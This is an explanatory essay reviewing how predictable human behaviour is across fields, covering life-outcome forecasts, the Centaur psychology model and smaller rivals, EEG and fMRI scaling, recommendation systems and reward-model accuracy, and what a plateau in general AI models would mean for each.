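Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why predictions fail, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 to 4, had been far from the best model's prediction.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data left out |
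|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt supported her and her mother |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her conflict with her mother was much worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

Nobody could have recorded Charles's term in the basement when he was nine, because it had not happened yet. A longer survey might have captured Lola's network, and a finer scale might have distinguished Hennessey from other children who gave the same answer. But the interviews did not reveal a small set of questions that would have greatly improved predictions for everyone. People's explanations after the fact also cannot show how often the same circumstances lead to a different result.

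The published version, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), notes that "more data" can mean more cases, more variables or both. The Challenge had too few cases for the variables it already had. A model with only 1,000 of those variables and an interaction between every pair would have to estimate 500,500 effects from 2,121 training cases.

### More hopeful results from sequences of events

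Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argue that lives look more predictable when the data are detailed enough. Their model, life2vec, is a Transformer trained on Danish registers covering about 6 million people. It treats each diagnosis, job or change of income as part of a sentence. It used records from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about 11% better than the best alternative.

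That is a real improvement, but 0.41 is far from perfect, and 11% is modest for such a rich dataset. Making the competing recurrent networks larger did not improve them. The Danish data also included diagnoses, which the organisers of the Dutch challenge had left out as too sensitive, and life2vec did better for people with more health records. Its success may therefore be due as much to the variables as to the Transformer. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, another group predicted age at death mainly from social and demographic facts. Their best R² was 0.013, and most predictions fell between 76 and 82 years.

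Few countries have registers like Denmark's, so researchers elsewhere may have to draw on knowledge from text. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the lives of about 65,000 people from a German survey, written out as short records in ordinary language. A language model has already learned from text, for example, that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate.

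| Model | Correct next event | Correct event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 50.4% | 8.8% |

LifeSentence was only slightly better than decision trees at predicting the next event, but much better at predicting both the event and the age at which it happened. Some of its advantage may come from the weakness of the models it was compared with. They failed to learn, for example, that the start of military service is almost always followed by its end, a pattern that should not require knowledge from text. Training on 18 kinds of task may also have helped LifeSentence. Comparing it with an identical network that had no earlier training on text would better test whether knowledge from text helps. In the Dutch challenge, where training cases were plentiful, a language model had no advantage.

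### Choices in psychology experiments

Psychologists can repeat an experiment many times under the same conditions, which makes choices in the laboratory easier to study than people's lives. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these choices and called the result Centaur.

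Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychological models. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

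Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, asked how much of this success depends on scale. They fine-tuned fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. They focused on eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that could all read equally long sessions. The table shows the typical probability these eight models gave to the choice a person made, calculated from their losses.

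| Test | Worst of the eight models | Best of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 58% | 60% |
| New experiments | 36% | 45% |

Model size hardly mattered on familiar experiments. With suitable fine-tuning settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times as large. Adding more data of the same kind brought diminishing returns. Four successive doublings of the training data lowered the largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. If the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, all further doublings combined would lower the loss by only about another 0.03.

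This looks like a noise ceiling, since people often choose differently in the same situation. Oh and Gobet caution that the limit could instead come from their training method, which may miss patterns that another method would find. All the models they compared learned in much the same way, so agreement between them can't show which explanation is right.

Performance on new experiments showed no sign of levelling off as models grew. In the Qwen3 family, a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.104 with fine-tuning, almost as much as the 0.118 without it. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better on these experiments than the best model with no training on the behavioural data. Good performance on unfamiliar experiments therefore seems to come largely from general pretraining.

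Some critics question what Centaur's scores show, because such models may mainly continue patterns in a person's earlier choices and ignore the experiment. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the content of what people saw and the feedback they received with generic wording. The models lost 76% of what they had learned from fine-tuning and did worse than chance. This is good evidence that they use the content, although a model may also do badly on such prompts because they differ from its training data.

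Other objections are harder to answer. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts the next choice well when given a person's real history, but does not behave like a person when it has to generate a whole session. In one task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, so the two groups disagree about the result as well as its meaning. On a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted people's behaviour better than Centaur did.

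*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that rewording moral scenarios could make models' answers diverge from people's, though Centaur and Llama matched people better than two OpenAI models did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour with no proposed mechanism of thought. This objection matters greatly for psychology, but less for measuring how predictable people are.

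### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals from the scalp. Each recording requires a person to come to a laboratory or clinic, so researchers must choose between recruiting more people and recording each one for longer.

In *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on four datasets, each with 109 to about 3,000 people. The networks had to detect abnormal recordings, recognise which movement a person was imagining, or identify stages of sleep. The researchers fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula with one term for the number of people, one for the amount of recording per person, and a floor on the loss. They fitted it using up to half of the people, then forecast the loss for three-quarters of the people and for all of them. The typical forecast error was below 0.1 in 17 of the 20 combinations of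 network and dataset.

The fitted floors are much less believable. In 11 of the 20 combinations the floor was zero, which would mean that enough data could eliminate every error. On the imagined-movement dataset, it was zero for four networks and 1.25 for the fifth, but all five were trained on the same recordings, so these numbers cannot all describe the noise in the data. The formula is useful for planning a somewhat larger study, but it does not show where EEG models will stop improving.

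Mauricio and colleagues advise recruiting more people once each recording is long enough, which they put at about two minutes for imagined movement, four minutes for detecting abnormal recordings and one night for sleep stages. Their direct comparison supports this advice only weakly. When they varied the number of people but kept the total amount of data roughly fixed, the results usually changed little. The clearest exception was the smallest set of imagined movements, where 5 people with 72 samples each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each.

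Cost can change whether it is better to scan more people or to scan each person for longer. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (2025), Leon Ooi and colleagues predicted traits such as cognitive ability from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, doubling the length improved predictions roughly as much as doubling the number of people. Because recruiting each person has a fixed cost, scans of about 30 minutes gave the best value on average.

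### Clicks and purchases

Recommendation systems predict what a person will click on, watch or buy, and the largest companies record billions of such actions. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), Newsha Ardalani and colleagues at Meta found that the error in predicting clicks fell towards a floor, following a power law, as data, parameters and computation grew. For the design they studied, adding parameters had almost stopped helping, and they recommended adding data.

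Two years later, Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues in another group at Meta reported better returns from scaling a different design in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. Their model treats a user's actions as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Its quality improved as a power law over a thousandfold range of training computation, and a version with 1.5 trillion parameters improved the company's main measure by 12.4% in live tests. The earlier plateau in parameters therefore came from the model's design, and people's clicks were more predictable than that plateau suggested.

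Clicks should be easier to predict than life outcomes. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* notes that a task may be unusually predictable when a person's past behaviour is a good guide to the same behaviour later, or when the forecast covers a very short time, such as a day. Predicting the next click meets both conditions, because a user's log contains thousands of earlier clicks and little can happen in the seconds before the next one.

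Most companies have far less data. In *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, Ding (2026) had 127 graduate students fit learning curves to 18 small datasets, including records of online shoppers, bank customers and people cancelling phone contracts. A power law with a floor fitted 78% of the curves well, though each curve had only seven points and the formula has three adjustable numbers. For boosted decision trees, among the best methods, the median exponent was 0.48. At that rate, ten times the data removes about two-thirds of the reducible error, compared with about half for the data term in Hoffmann's formula for text. Such models approach their limit with relatively few cases.

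### Human ratings used to train AI

Developers also need to predict human judgments to train chatbots. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

People often disagree about which answer is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who rated the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the raters' choices with about 72% accuracy.

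The rate at which raters agree does not determine the highest accuracy possible for a model that knows nothing about the individual rater. Suppose that on every question 84% of raters prefer one answer. Two randomly chosen raters then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, but a model that always picks the more popular answer is right 84% of the time. Now suppose that raters are unanimous on 46% of the questions and evenly split on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time, but no such model can be right more than 73% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 73% and 84%, so the reward model could have been at its limit or up to 12 points below it.

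Collecting several ratings of the same answers would narrow this range by showing which questions divide people. In earlier work at OpenAI, scale was still bringing slow gains. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of ratings raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their largest reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single person.

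### Which limit each field has reached

| Field | Effect of more cases | Effect of larger or more general models | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, from registers | Small after 100,000 people | None so far | Missing variables and chance |
| Other life outcomes, from surveys | Little tested | Mixed | Missing variables, chance and few cases |
| Familiar psychology experiments | Small and shrinking | Almost none after fine-tuning | Inconsistent choices, or the training method |
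| New psychology experiments | Little tested | Large | General knowledge from pretraining |
| EEG | Still helpful, but slowing | Depends on the design | Number of people |
| Clicks on large platforms | Steady | Steady with a suitable design | Data and computation |
| Ratings of chatbot answers | Slow | Slow | Disagreement between raters |

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing the best existing accuracy with the ceiling before investing in better algorithms, since a large gap suggests room for improvement. The Dutch study shows why the ceiling must be based on the variables the model will have. Predictions of births are well below the accuracy limit set by biology, but very different algorithms reached similar scores on the register data, so they may already be close to the best possible with that data alone.

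### What a plateau in general models would change

Nobody has observed how a lasting plateau in general models would affect these fields, so the following is inference from the studies above.

Forecasters would probably lose little from a plateau in fields where predictions are already nearly as accurate as they can be, because they have gained little there from the growth of general models. On the Dutch registers, a language model did slightly worse than decision trees, so a better language model might add nothing. On familiar psychology experiments, a small model already does about as well as a much larger one.

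The main reason for doubt is that similar scores do not prove a ceiling exists. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard methods, and they note that newer models, pretrained on many different tables of data, might do better. Chen and colleagues' work on financial data suggests that a real pattern can go undetected when the record is too short. For several years, click models of one design seemed to gain little from size, until researchers tried a different design. If general models would eventually have found such patterns, a plateau would hold these fields back more than present results suggest.

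*If scaling plateaued, fields short of informative data would depend more on measurement.* A single question about intentions improved the Dutch forecasts more than data on millions of extra people did. Composite scales were more predictable than single answers, and EEG models still improve as researchers recruit more people. None of these gains requires a better general model. They would matter relatively more after a plateau, because waiting for better algorithms would be less likely to help.

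But better measurement may not be enough. The Fragile Families survey already had thousands of variables chosen by experts, and the interviews did not produce a short list of missing questions. No survey of nine-year-olds can record what will happen to them at 14. Better general models might also help with measurement, for example by turning long interviews or medical notes into usable variables. A plateau would slow that progress too.

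Large recommendation systems learn mainly from their own logs, so they could keep improving as users produced more data, even if general models stalled because the web had run out of useful text. But if general models stalled because the Transformer itself had reached a limit, recommendation systems with a similar design might stall too.

*Fields that borrow from text models would lose a source of gains.* The best evidence is that larger models predict new psychology experiments much better and keep most of this advantage after fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues likewise found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur generalised less well than the full model. LifeSentence suggests that borrowing also helps with life histories, but this evidence is weaker because it lacks a clean comparison.

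Researchers in these fields use models well behind the frontier, so they could keep improving their predictions for some years after general models stopped improving. If the trend that Oh and Gobet measured continued beyond their largest model, moving from 14 billion to a trillion parameters would lower the loss on new experiments by about 0.19, as much as fine-tuning typically lowered it on familiar ones. Models of that size with public weights already exist, and falling computing costs would make them easier to use.

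The effect would also depend on which kind of training plateaued. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned base models because Binz and colleagues had found in later work that post-training makes models match human behaviour less closely. A model trained to give correct answers may become worse at predicting the mistakes people make. If post-training generally has this effect, these fields depend on better pretraining, and reinforcement learning could not make up for a plateau in pretraining, however much it improved models at mathematics and programming.
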